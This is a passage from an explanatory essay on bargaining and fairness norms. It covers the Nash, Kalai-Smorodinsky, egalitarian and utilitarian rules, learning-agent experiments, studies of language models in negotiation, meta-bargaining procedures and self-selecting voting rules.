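The egalitarian rule requires equal gains, so U₁ − 1 = 2(U₂ − 1). Substituting this into the equation for the frontier gives 5U₂² − 4U₂ − 3 = 0, so U₂ is about 1.27 and U₁ about 1.54. Doubling agent 2's utilities makes it appear to gain twice as much from any agreement, so the rule gives it less.

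| Rule, with agent 2's utility doubled | Share for project 1 | U₁ | U₂ in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Egalitarian | 60% | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Utilitarian | 20% | 0.89 | 1.79 |

A utilitarian can reply that the units ought to matter, because if a unit of agent 2's utility represents twice as much benefit as a unit of agent 1's, then project 2 should get more. But this requires a way to compare benefits between agents, which we can't get from their preferences alone.

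Agents can avoid the comparison by rescaling their utility functions to a common standard, such as equal variance across outcomes, before adding them up. Treutlein argues against this with a small game in which both agents' utilities already have equal variance. Without a compromise, each gets 0. The outcome with the largest sum is worth −1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, so agent 1 would do better to refuse. Treutlein concludes that agents should pick a point on the Pareto frontier directly, using a bargaining rule that leaves nobody worse off than without a compromise.

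### Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky?

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both avoid the problem with units, and choosing between them is harder. Treutlein prefers the Nash rule, partly because it also emerges from models of how self-interested agents haggle. In the most common model, two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by δ, a fraction below 1. A proposer who keeps a share s must leave the other agent as much as that agent could get by rejecting and proposing next. So 1 − s = δs, and s = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.5, the first proposer gets 67%. If δ is 0.99, it gets 50.3%. As the agents become more patient, the split approaches the Nash agreement. This support for the Nash rule depends on the haggling procedure, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* warns that a negotiation result means little without the procedure and the value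 of δ.

Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treats agents who share a goal. Suppose three agents are dividing a surplus of 1, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives half to the shared goal and half to the third agent's. The Nash rule maximizes the product of all three agents' gains, which gives the shared goal two-thirds. Treutlein finds this fairer, since two of the three agents hold that goal. But under the Nash rule, one party could also raise its share from half to two-thirds by sending two representatives to negotiate.

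The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule may be closer than the Nash rule to what people find fair. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) explains that the Nash rule tends to react more strongly when one side has a bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. So two well-meaning agents could each have a good reason to follow a different rule.

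### What a mismatch costs

Stastny and colleagues call this situation normative disagreement. Both agents are willing to cooperate, but they apply different principles for choosing the agreement.

In the example of the two foundations, with agent 2's utility in doubled units, agent 1 follows the egalitarian rule and gives 60% of the resources at site 1 to project 1. Agent 2 follows the Nash rule and gives 50% of the resources at site 2 to project 1. Agent 1 then gets about 1.48 and agent 2 about 1.34, in the original units. Because the shares differ, the outcome is no longer Pareto-optimal, but each agent loses only about a tenth of one per cent. If each site's benefits are drawn as an arrow of length 1 and the two arrows differ by an angle θ, their combined length is 2cos(θ/2). Here θ is about 5.5 degrees, so the combined length is 1.998, compared with a maximum of 2.

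Even stubborn agents do well in this game. Suppose each foundation insists on the agreement that leaves the other with no gain, and so spends 75% of its resources on its own project. Both then get 1.37, nearly as much as the 1.41 from an equal split.

The same kind of disagreement is disastrous in a different base game. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the game in which two people choose a concert.

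| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, because the payoffs total 5 there and 4 at Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, because the worse-off agent gets 2 there and only 1 at Bach. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select a fair coin toss between the two concerts, which gives agent 1 an average of 3 and agent 2 an average of 1.5. If agent 1 follows the utilitarian rule and agent 2 the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. If agent 1 always goes to Bach and agent 2 follows the coin, they meet half the time, and agent 1 averages 2 and agent 2 averages 0.5.

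The foundations can reach a compromise without planning to, because each controls its own site and small differences in shares have small effects. No compromise is available to the concert-goers. A protocol can also put the foundations in the same position. If they could only sign a joint plan, and any difference between their proposals cancelled it, the gap between 60% and 50% would return both to 1.

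Asymmetry creates room for reasonable disagreement. In the symmetric concert game, every impartial rule selects the fair coin toss, so agents who accept impartiality have nothing to dispute. Even in asymmetric games, impartial rules exclude some Pareto-optimal agreements. For example, no impartial rule selects (1, 11) over (15, 10).

### Learning agents with different norms

In an early study from 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms known for producing cooperation could cope with normative disagreement. The agents were small neural networks or simple tables of probabilities, trained by reinforcement learning.

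The agents played four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game called Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In Coin Game, a red player and a blue player each earn 1 point for picking up any coin, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was the concert game above, played repeatedly, and the other was a new version of Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time. The players can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". Always collecting the Cooperation coin maximises the total reward, but one player benefits more. A rule based on both total reward and equality therefore allows the disadvantaged player to take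 a Disagreement coin occasionally.

The study used two learning algorithms. Under Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour while accounting for how the change will affect what the other learns next. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. The other algorithm, amTFT(w), is a form of tit-for-tat. It trains a pair of policies to maximise a chosen welfare function w, which scores outcomes for both agents together. It also trains a punishment policy, which an agent switches to when it detects that its partner has deviated. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, a utilitarian one that sums the agents' rewards and an "inequity-averse" version that subtracts a penalty for differences between their recent rewards.

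They then compared self-play, where agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, where agents from separate training runs meet for the first time. Cross-play better indicates what would happen if two companies trained their negotiators separately.

No single welfare function could score the results without taking sides. The study therefore measured how far each outcome had moved from failed cooperation towards the best possible outcome, according to whichever welfare function gave the highest score. For an outcome π, a failed outcome π_d and a set W of welfare functions,

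score(π) = the largest value, over w in W, of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max w − w(π_d)].

If the set W contains the utilitarian and egalitarian welfare functions, then in the concert game the agents score 1 for going to the same concert, whether Bach or Stravinsky, and 0 for going to different ones. A low score therefore means the agents failed by every welfare function in W.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained partners. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the concert game, LOLA agents reached Pareto-optimal outcomes in self-play, but separate runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate with each other. In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT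 agents punished their partners for some moves that were meant to be fair, mistaking them for cheating.

The researchers made some choices that limit what the sizes of these effects can show. They discarded utilitarian runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome in the concert game, which made the contrast between norms sharper than training alone produced. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA mostly learned egalitarian behaviour, so the comparison between "different" norms there relies on small differences. Agents using amTFT also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators seldom do.

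### Flexible agents and how to exploit them

A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving amTFT a set W of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent starts with one function from W and draws again from W if it sees that its partner is following a different welfare function. It punishes its partner only for genuine defection.

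In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. The results for the asymmetric Coin Game were more mixed:

| | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequity-averse only | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

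The mismatch lowered scores only when the utilitarian player was the advantaged one. A plausible explanation is that an advantaged utilitarian player punishes a partner who takes Disagreement coins, while a disadvantaged utilitarian player never takes them, so its partner has nothing to punish. Making player 1 flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making player 2 flexible instead raised it to 0.69.

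Flexibility has a price, however. An agent that accepts either norm ends up following the norm of a partner who accepts only one. In the concert game, agent 1 prefers the utilitarian norm and agent 2 the egalitarian one. Suppose each can either insist on its favourite or accept both. If the game is long enough for early mismatches not to matter, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, the payoffs per round are:

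| | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each agent does best to insist on its own rules if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. If both are flexible, each therefore has a reason to start insisting, but if both insist, they get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent's favourite norm leads to an equilibrium, and each agent plays its own part in its favourite. Agent 1 then can't get more than it would if both followed agent 2's norm. Otherwise it would gain by departing from agent 2's equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. Likewise, agent 2 can't get more than it would under agent 1's norm. In the concert game, these limits are 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. A policy that does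 better than this against partners with other norms is no longer part of an equilibrium, and some partner can exploit it.

If both agents insist on their own rules, their payoffs may fall far below these limits. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of repeated games, agents with rival welfare functions can treat the first mismatch as a defection and punish it forever. Each agent then eventually gets the worst payoff the other can impose. This could happen even to the two foundations if they met repeatedly. If agent 2 treated anything other than an equal split as cheating, it would respond to agent 1's 60% by keeping all its own resources, and they would lose the whole surplus over a disagreement that had previously lost them almost nothing.

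*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found the same trade-off in a simulated concert game. When two agents of the same inflexible type played each other, each stuck to its favourite event and both earned nothing. Against agents that learned from experience, the inflexible type got its preferred outcome every time because the learners adapted.

### Do language-model agents bring different norms?

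Language models show preferences among fairness standards even when no one specifies a welfare function. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models dividing resources as neutral planners maximised total welfare unless the task explicitly called for fairness. Models given a persona that cared about a particular fairness standard did not consistently follow that standard. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah) found that several models favoured collective welfare over equal distribution even after being told to be fair.

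The norm a model applies seems to depend partly on the question. *Fair Like Us* (2026) asked models to judge finished allocations. Most of them rated envy-free allocations, in which nobody would prefer another person's bundle, as fair more often than people did, and rated every other standard as fair less often. None of these studies had the models bargain, so they show that the conditions for normative disagreement exist but don't measure the losses it causes.

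The ultimatum game comes closer to this situation. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Araujo and Uhlig, in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, found that models' choices varied widely but were predictable from the stakes and the type of opponent. A Becker Friedman Institute brief, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), describes three patterns. Some models keep as much as they can and accept almost any offer, some reject low offers as people do, and some give away much more than half. If a model of the first kind made an offer to one of the second, both would end with nothing, like the mismatched concert-goers. Araujo and Uhlig found that models explained offers of much more than half by the risk of rejection, so these offers are less generous than they look.

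Equal division, an obvious candidate for a shared norm, can be wasteful. In the negotiations that *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied, agents with different projects requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The rate of equal splits ranged from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

It may also be unclear what agents should divide equally. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that traded coloured chips to cross a board. On its asymmetric boards, the stronger player can score 70 alone, the weaker player scores 0 without help, and together they can score 140. Equal final scores would give the stronger player nothing for its help, while equal gains would mean scores of 105 and 35. The models performed poorly on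 these boards, but each played only against a copy of itself, so a clash between independently acquired norms is unlikely to be the main cause.

Low scores in negotiation benchmarks can have other causes. In the buyer-seller negotiations of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fair. The benchmark counts a deal as fair if the product of the two sides' normalised gains is at least 0.20, which is a version of the Nash standard. This threshold is lenient, since one side can take up to 72% of the surplus. The models' main difficulty was reaching efficient deals, which agents can fail to do even when they share exactly the same norm.

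Talking does not reliably help agents settle on one equilibrium. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the concert game. Pairs of GPT-4o agents that could not communicate went from almost complete misalignment to moderate alignment, while pairs that could communicate improved only slightly. The study ran the concert game fewer times, and results varied considerably between models and languages.

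In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate for three rounds over how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent retrieved documents on an assigned ethical framework (utilitarian, egalitarian, Rawlsian, libertarian, prioritarian or care ethics). Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The final allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. The agents with a framework moderated their partners' bias without eliminating it, but did not consistently optimise the framework they had been given. The study did not test two agents with different but defensible principles, which is the central case of normative disagreement.

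A norm-adaptive agent must first work out which norm its partner follows, and current language models are bad at this. Liu and Nalisnick (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed agents in a debating community with invented norms that controlled who could take part. The agents failed to learn the norms even when doing so would have improved their accuracy. When members also had habits that nobody enforced, the agents copied the habits along with the rules, even under explicit penalties for copying the habits. In *NormGym* (2026), agents learned only from their own violations and ignored the evidence in others' behavior. Training barely changed this. An agent that learns a partner's norm only by breaking it could lose heavily in a game where the partner punishes violations.

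Developers could instead fix a norm in advance. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists partial commitments that include putting strong norms of impartiality for bargaining into an auditable model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave. This would exclude demands that no impartial rule supports. But the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules are all impartial, so two developers could both honour the commitment while their agents follow different rules and fail to coordinate.

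## Can agents agree on a rule for choosing rules?

Two agents that favour different bargaining rules can treat the choice of rule as a game in which each agent's move is the rule it proposes. Economists call this meta-bargaining. Van Damme (1986) introduced the first model of it in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*.

In van Damme's procedure, each agent names a bargaining rule and keeps to it. An agent demands the utility that its own rule would give it. If some agreement meets both demands, the dispute is over. If none does, the procedure removes every agreement that gives either agent more than it has just demanded, and the agents apply their rules again to the agreements that remain. In symbols, if agent 1 proposes the rule f, agent 2 proposes the rule g, and Sₜ is the set of agreements left in round t, then

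Sₜ₊₁ = all (U₁, U₂) in Sₜ with U₁ ≤ f₁(Sₜ) and U₂ ≤ g₂(Sₜ).

Here f₁ is what f gives agent 1, and g₂ is what g gives agent 2. The cuts can change what a rule selects in the next round, even though no agent loses an agreement that gives it what it asked for.

### A worked example

Suppose disagreement gives both agents 0, and the boundary of the possible agreements runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) and from there to (1, 0). On the sloping part, U₂ = 2 − 2U₁. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two utilities, so it selects (0.5, 1). Each agent could get at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them equal amounts and selects (0.67, 0.67). Agent 1 therefore proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and agent 2 proposes the Nash rule.

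Agent 1 demands 0.67 and agent 2 demands 1. No agreement provides both, so the procedure caps each agent at its own demand. The cap on agent 2 changes nothing, but the cap on agent 1 lowers the maximum agent 1 could get. If that maximum is m, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now requires U₁/m = U₂, so agent 1 demands 2m/(2m + 1).

| Round | Most agent 1 could get | Agent 1's demand (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Agent 2's demand (Nash) |
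|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1 |

Agent 1's demand keeps falling towards 0.5, where m equals 2m/(2m + 1). Agent 2's demand stays at 1 because removing agreements that the Nash rule did not select leaves its choice unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The outcome therefore approaches agent 2's proposal, (0.5, 1).

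The Nash rule can also favour agent 1. In the earlier example where it selected an agreement worth (1, 0.7), agent 1 would propose the Nash rule and agent 2 would propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Agent 2's demand would then fall from 0.77 to 0.72 to 0.71, and on towards 0.70.

Working out all four combinations of proposals in the present example gives the following game.

| | Agent 2 proposes Nash | Agent 2 proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky |
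|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 proposes Nash** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.67 |
| **Agent 1 proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0.5, 1 | 0.67, 0.67 |

If both agents propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, agent 2 can raise its payoff from 0.67 to 1 by switching to the Nash rule, so that pair of proposals isn't an equilibrium. Both proposing the Nash rule is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for agent 1 to propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and agent 2 to propose the Nash rule, which still results in the Nash agreement.

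Van Damme's theorem generalises part of this. In any bargaining problem, if both agents propose the Nash rule, neither can gain by switching to another admissible rule. No other admissible rule has this property in every problem. An agent that wants the Nash agreement can therefore safely propose the Nash rule without knowing which admissible rule the other will propose.

The top right cell of the table shows that the procedure can produce an inefficient agreement. When agent 1 proposes the Nash rule and agent 2 the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each asks for the smaller of the two amounts on offer to it. Capping each agent at the amount it asked for leaves a rectangle of agreements whose best corner is (0.5, 0.67), although (0.5, 1) was available and would have given agent 2 more without giving agent 1 less. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the procedure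 is not Pareto-optimal and proposes a modified version that reaches the same conclusions.

### Which rules may the agents propose?

The theorem covers only bargaining rules that satisfy four conditions: Pareto-optimality, symmetry between the agents, independence of the units of utility, and risk sensitivity. A rule is risk sensitive if an agent never does worse with a more risk-averse partner. For example, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an agent dividing a pie gets half with a partner who values a share in proportion to its size, and more than half with the risk-averse partner described earlier.

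*Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (1983) proves that a rule is risk sensitive if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, Pareto-optimality and independence of units, and leaves no agent worse off than disagreement. The Nash rule therefore belongs to van Damme's class. The paper also constructs a continuous rule that meets all of those conditions except independence of irrelevant alternatives and is not risk sensitive, so requiring risk sensitivity excludes some otherwise reasonable rules.

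Whether the agents reach agreement can depend on which rules are excluded. Van Damme's agents are not allowed to propose the egalitarian rule because it depends on the units of utility. If agent 1 proposed it anyway in the worked example, it would also select (0.67, 0.67). But like the Nash rule, it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so capping agent 1 at 0.67 leaves agent 1's demand at 0.67. Agent 2's demand stays at 1, and the agents remain deadlocked however many rounds they play.

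The two foundations would have the same trouble in their earlier dispute between the egalitarian and Nash rules. They lost almost nothing when each acted on its own rule at its own site, but under van Damme's procedure they would never reach an agreement, because their demands lie beyond the Pareto frontier and neither cap would change either demand. The procedure also wouldn't help a utilitarian and an egalitarian choose between Bach and Stravinsky, since both of their rules are outside the class.

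The symmetry condition exists for a similar reason. Without it, an agent could propose a dictatorial rule that always gives it the most it could possibly get. The caps would never lower its demand for that maximum, because nobody else's demand limits it.

*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes these restrictions with a different procedure. Any number of agents can take part, each can propose any bargaining rule, and the result is again the Nash agreement.

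### Other procedures favour other rules

The Nash rule also has support from an older account of haggling. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes a process of mutual compromise, studied by Frederik Zeuthen and later John Harsanyi, that leads to the Nash agreement. In Zeuthen's account, each agent divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose if talks failed, and the agent with the smaller ratio gives way. In the worked example, agent 1 proposes utilities of (0.67, 0.67) and agent 2 proposes (0.5, 1). Agent 1 would lose 0.17 out of 0.67 (25%) by accepting agent 2's offer, while agent 2 would lose 0.33 out of 1 (33%) by accepting agent 1's, so agent 1 makes the next concession. Under this rule, the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of utilities always concedes, so the process moves towards the largest product.

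Other procedures select different rules. Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is always an equilibrium. Chun's mechanism does not satisfy Pareto-optimality, but *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes this and still selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) changes Chun's mechanism in another way, so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

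A procedure can also raise the disagreement point instead of lowering the agents' demands. Anbarci and Yi's (1992) Minimal Agreement Procedure, from *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches the Pareto frontier. A simple way to raise it is to guarantee each agent the smaller of the two amounts it would get under the proposals. In the worked example, the proposals are (0.5, 1) and (0.67, 0.67), so agent 1 is guaranteed 0.5 and agent 2 is guaranteed 0.67. Only a short, straight piece of the frontier improves on this for both agents. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select its midpoint, about (0.58, 0.83), so the agents no longer disagree.

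Agents could also average their proposals, but this gives them a reason to exaggerate. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, shows that under such a procedure each agent's unique dominant strategy is to propose its own dictatorial rule. The two extreme proposals balance each other, so the result is still moderate. It is known as the discrete Raiffa solution.

In the worked example, the calculation starts at (0, 0) and finds the best result for each agent that leaves the other at 0. These results are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), becomes the new disagreement point. From there, agent 1 could get at most 0.75 without reducing agent 2's payoff, and agent 2 could get at most 1 without reducing agent 1's. Averaging (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) gives about (0.63, 0.75), which is on the frontier.

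Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) propose another procedure, Unanimous-Concession, in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*. It produces the Nash agreement when the agents hold dual egalitarian criteria, in the paper's terms, even if neither agent proposed the Nash rule.

The choice of procedure has the following effect on the two agents in the worked example.

| Procedure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
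|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's caps | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Guaranteeing the smaller amount | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Averaging | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| A procedure that supports the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second row assumes that the agents sincerely propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules, and the other rows use the equilibrium proposals. Every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The agents rank the procedures in opposite orders, with agent 1 preferring those lower in the table, so they disagree about procedures just as they disagreed about bargaining rules. Under van Damme's theorem, agents who have already accepted his procedure have a reason to propose the Nash rule, but agent 1 could reasonably refuse the procedure. This disagreement arises even when everyone knows both utility functions. If agents could also misreport their values, they would have more ways to influence the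 outcome.

### Voting on the voting rule

Groups face a similar problem when they vote on how to vote. Suppose a committee must choose one of three options, and everyone knows everyone's preferences. The members can work out which option each voting rule would select, and they rank the rules by how much they like the results. A rule is self-selective if it selects itself when the committee uses it to choose from a set of voting rules that includes it.

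Two familiar rules can fail this test against each other. Under plurality voting, each member names a favourite and the option named most often wins. Under the Borda rule, an option gets 2 points from each member who ranks it first and 1 from each who ranks it second. Consider nine members:

| Number of members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

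Plurality voting selects a, with 4 votes. The Borda rule selects b, with 12 points against 8 for a and 7 for c. Five of the nine members prefer b to a, so if the committee takes a plurality vote on which rule to use, the Borda rule wins 5 to 4.

In a committee of five, three members rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The Borda rule selects b, with 7 points against 6 for a, while plurality voting selects a. Three of the five members prefer a to b, so they prefer plurality voting to the Borda rule. If the committee uses the Borda rule to choose between these two rules, it selects plurality voting, because the Borda rule is the same as a majority vote when there are only two options.

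The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, within a certain class of rules, the only ones that always select themselves are dictatorial, meaning that they always follow the same person. The class consists of rules that select exactly one winner from any finite number of options and are both neutral, meaning that they treat all options alike, and unanimous, meaning that they select an option that everybody ranks first. The theorem applies when there are at least three options, and it requires a rule to select itself from every possible menu of rules, whatever the voters' preferences. When several rules on the menu would lead to the same result, Koray allows ties between them to be broken in the tested rule's favour, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass.

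Any rule that decides two-way votes by majority will sometimes reject itself. Suppose one member ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three members prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whichever option the rule selects, a majority prefers another. If the members then vote between this rule and one that selects the option the majority prefers, the second rule wins. A dictatorial rule avoids this problem because the dictator always likes its result at least as much as any other rule's.

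Koray's result is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions for combining people's rankings of three or more options. But "every possible menu" is a very strong requirement, because a menu may include a strange rule that nobody would propose except to defeat the rule under test. Koray and Arkadii Slinko later found that some non-dictatorial rules are self-selective when a constitution excludes rules with inefficient outcomes from the menu.

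Short menus of familiar rules are even more likely to include a rule that selects itself. Mostapha Diss and Vincent Merlin (2010) studied a menu of three: plurality voting, the Borda rule, and antiplurality voting, in which each member votes against one option and the option with the fewest such votes wins. They call a menu stable if at least one rule on it selects itself. For a large group whose members are equally likely to rank the three rules in any order, they found that the menu is stable with probability 84.49%.

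This figure follows from how often each rule selects itself. By symmetry, each of the three does so one-third of the time, so their probabilities add up to 100%, but this sum counts cases where more than one rule selects itself multiple times. Plurality and Borda both select themselves about 4.0% of the time, as do Borda and antiplurality, while plurality and antiplurality both do so 7.8% of the time. All three select themselves 0.3% of the time. Subtracting the overlap for each pair and adding back the overlap for all three gives a probability of 100% − 15.8% + 0.3%, or about 84.5%, that at least one rule selects itself.

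In the remaining 15.5% of cases, every rule on the menu would select another rule instead of itself. Plurality voting might select the Borda rule while the Borda rule selects plurality voting, and the committee could keep switching between them. The figure depends on rankings being random, which they won't be in real committees. Stability is also a weaker property than Koray's, since the rule that selects itself may differ from case to case. When two rules on the menu both select themselves, the committee still has to choose between them.

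### Constitutions that survive their own amendment rule

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) modelled a committee that expects to use a voting rule for years without knowing which proposals will come up. Each member supports a future change with some probability, and the rule is a threshold, the number of votes needed to pass a change. Each member prefers the threshold that makes decisions most likely to match their wishes. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes to replace it when the current threshold decides how many votes are enough.

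In a hypothetical committee, two reformers favour every proposed change, and three moderates each independently favour a given change with probability 1/2. If a change needs three votes, it passes when at least one moderate supports it, and if it needs four, it passes when at least two do. The table below shows how often each kind of member gets the decision it wants.

| Votes needed for a change | Each reformer | Each moderate |
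|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 13% | 63% |

Simple majority rule doesn't last in this committee, because all three moderates prefer a threshold of four to a threshold of three, and three votes are enough to change the rule. A threshold of four is self-stable, since only the two reformers want to go back to three. A threshold of five would not be self-stable, since everyone prefers four.

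The committee could also adopt a constitution with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the ordinary threshold. If ordinary decisions need three votes and amendments need four, the three moderates are one vote short, and majority rule survives. Barberà and Jackson proved that every society in their model has at least one self-stable constitution of this kind, but that some societies have none if they use the same threshold for both. This is a reason for the common practice of making constitutions harder to change than ordinary laws.

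However, more than one constitution can be self-stable. With an amendment threshold of four, this committee would keep an ordinary threshold of three if it started with three, and four if it started with four. The members have the same preferences in both cases but make different decisions because they inherited different rules.

### Where does the regress stop?

A committee that uses a rule to choose its rules can ask how it should choose that higher rule, and so on without end. If every choice of rule needed a prior agreement on how to choose, no group could choose a rule. Two bargainers have the same problem if they disagree about whether to use van Damme's procedure or an averaging procedure.

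This kind of regress may at least converge. In the worked example, suppose the agents move up a level and bargain over the stretch of frontier between their favoured agreements, (0.5, 1) and (0.67, 0.67), each using its own rule again. If they still get nothing when they fail to agree, the Nash rule again selects (0.5, 1), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now selects about (0.57, 0.86). At the next level they bargain over the shorter stretch between these two agreements, and agent 1's payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky proposal falls to 0.53. Van Damme's procedure produced the same numbers, so one can think of his rounds as successive levels of the dispute.

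But suppose that if the agents fail to agree at the second level, each gets the smaller of its two possible amounts, 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.67 for agent 2. Both rules then select (0.58, 0.83), and the regress ends after one step. So even when the regress converges, the result depends on what happens if the agents fail to agree at the higher level, and someone has to settle that too.

Agents may instead stop the regress without a rule if one solution stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point. For example, people who have to meet in a city but haven't arranged a place can often find each other by going to its most famous landmark. In the original two-site example, an equal split could be the focal point. The agents would only need to expect each other to notice it, and wouldn't have to agree on why it is fair.

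Focal points help less when bargaining rules conflict. In the worked example, (0.67, 0.67) stands out because the numbers are equal, and (0.5, 1) stands out because it has the largest total and lies at a corner of the frontier. Each agent can therefore sincerely regard its own favourite as the obvious choice. The equality disappears if agent 2 states its utility in different units.

An existing default often works better. Most groups inherit their first rule from a founder, a law or habit, and keep it until someone uses that rule to replace it. This ends the regress in practice, but gives an advantage to the members whom the inherited rule happens to suit. In the committee of reformers and moderates, the reformers have good reason to defend an inherited majority rule with a high amendment threshold, and the moderates to call it arbitrary.

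A default also lasts only as long as enough agents go along with it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required the legislatures of all thirteen states to approve any amendment. The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution and changed the rule for adopting it, so that it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified. Eleven states had ratified by the time the new government began work in 1789, and North Carolina and Rhode Island joined later.

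## What changes when agents may choose any program?

Agents who disagree about procedures can still make their behaviour depend on what the others will do. Gauthier's constrained maximisers did this, but they had only a few dispositions to choose from. Other theorists have extended the choice to any rule of conduct that an agent could write as a computer program and show to its partner.

### Strategies that respond to strategies

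According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically, in work dating from 1971. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) explains the problem he faced, which is that two agents acting simultaneously cannot react to each other's actions. Howard solved this with a hierarchy of "metagames", in which the strategies at each level respond only to strategies from the level below.

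One level above the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 chooses a response to agent 1's action instead of choosing an action directly. It can cooperate regardless, defect regardless, imitate agent 1 or do the opposite. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. If agent 2 imitates, agent 1 will cooperate, but then agent 2 would do better to defect regardless.

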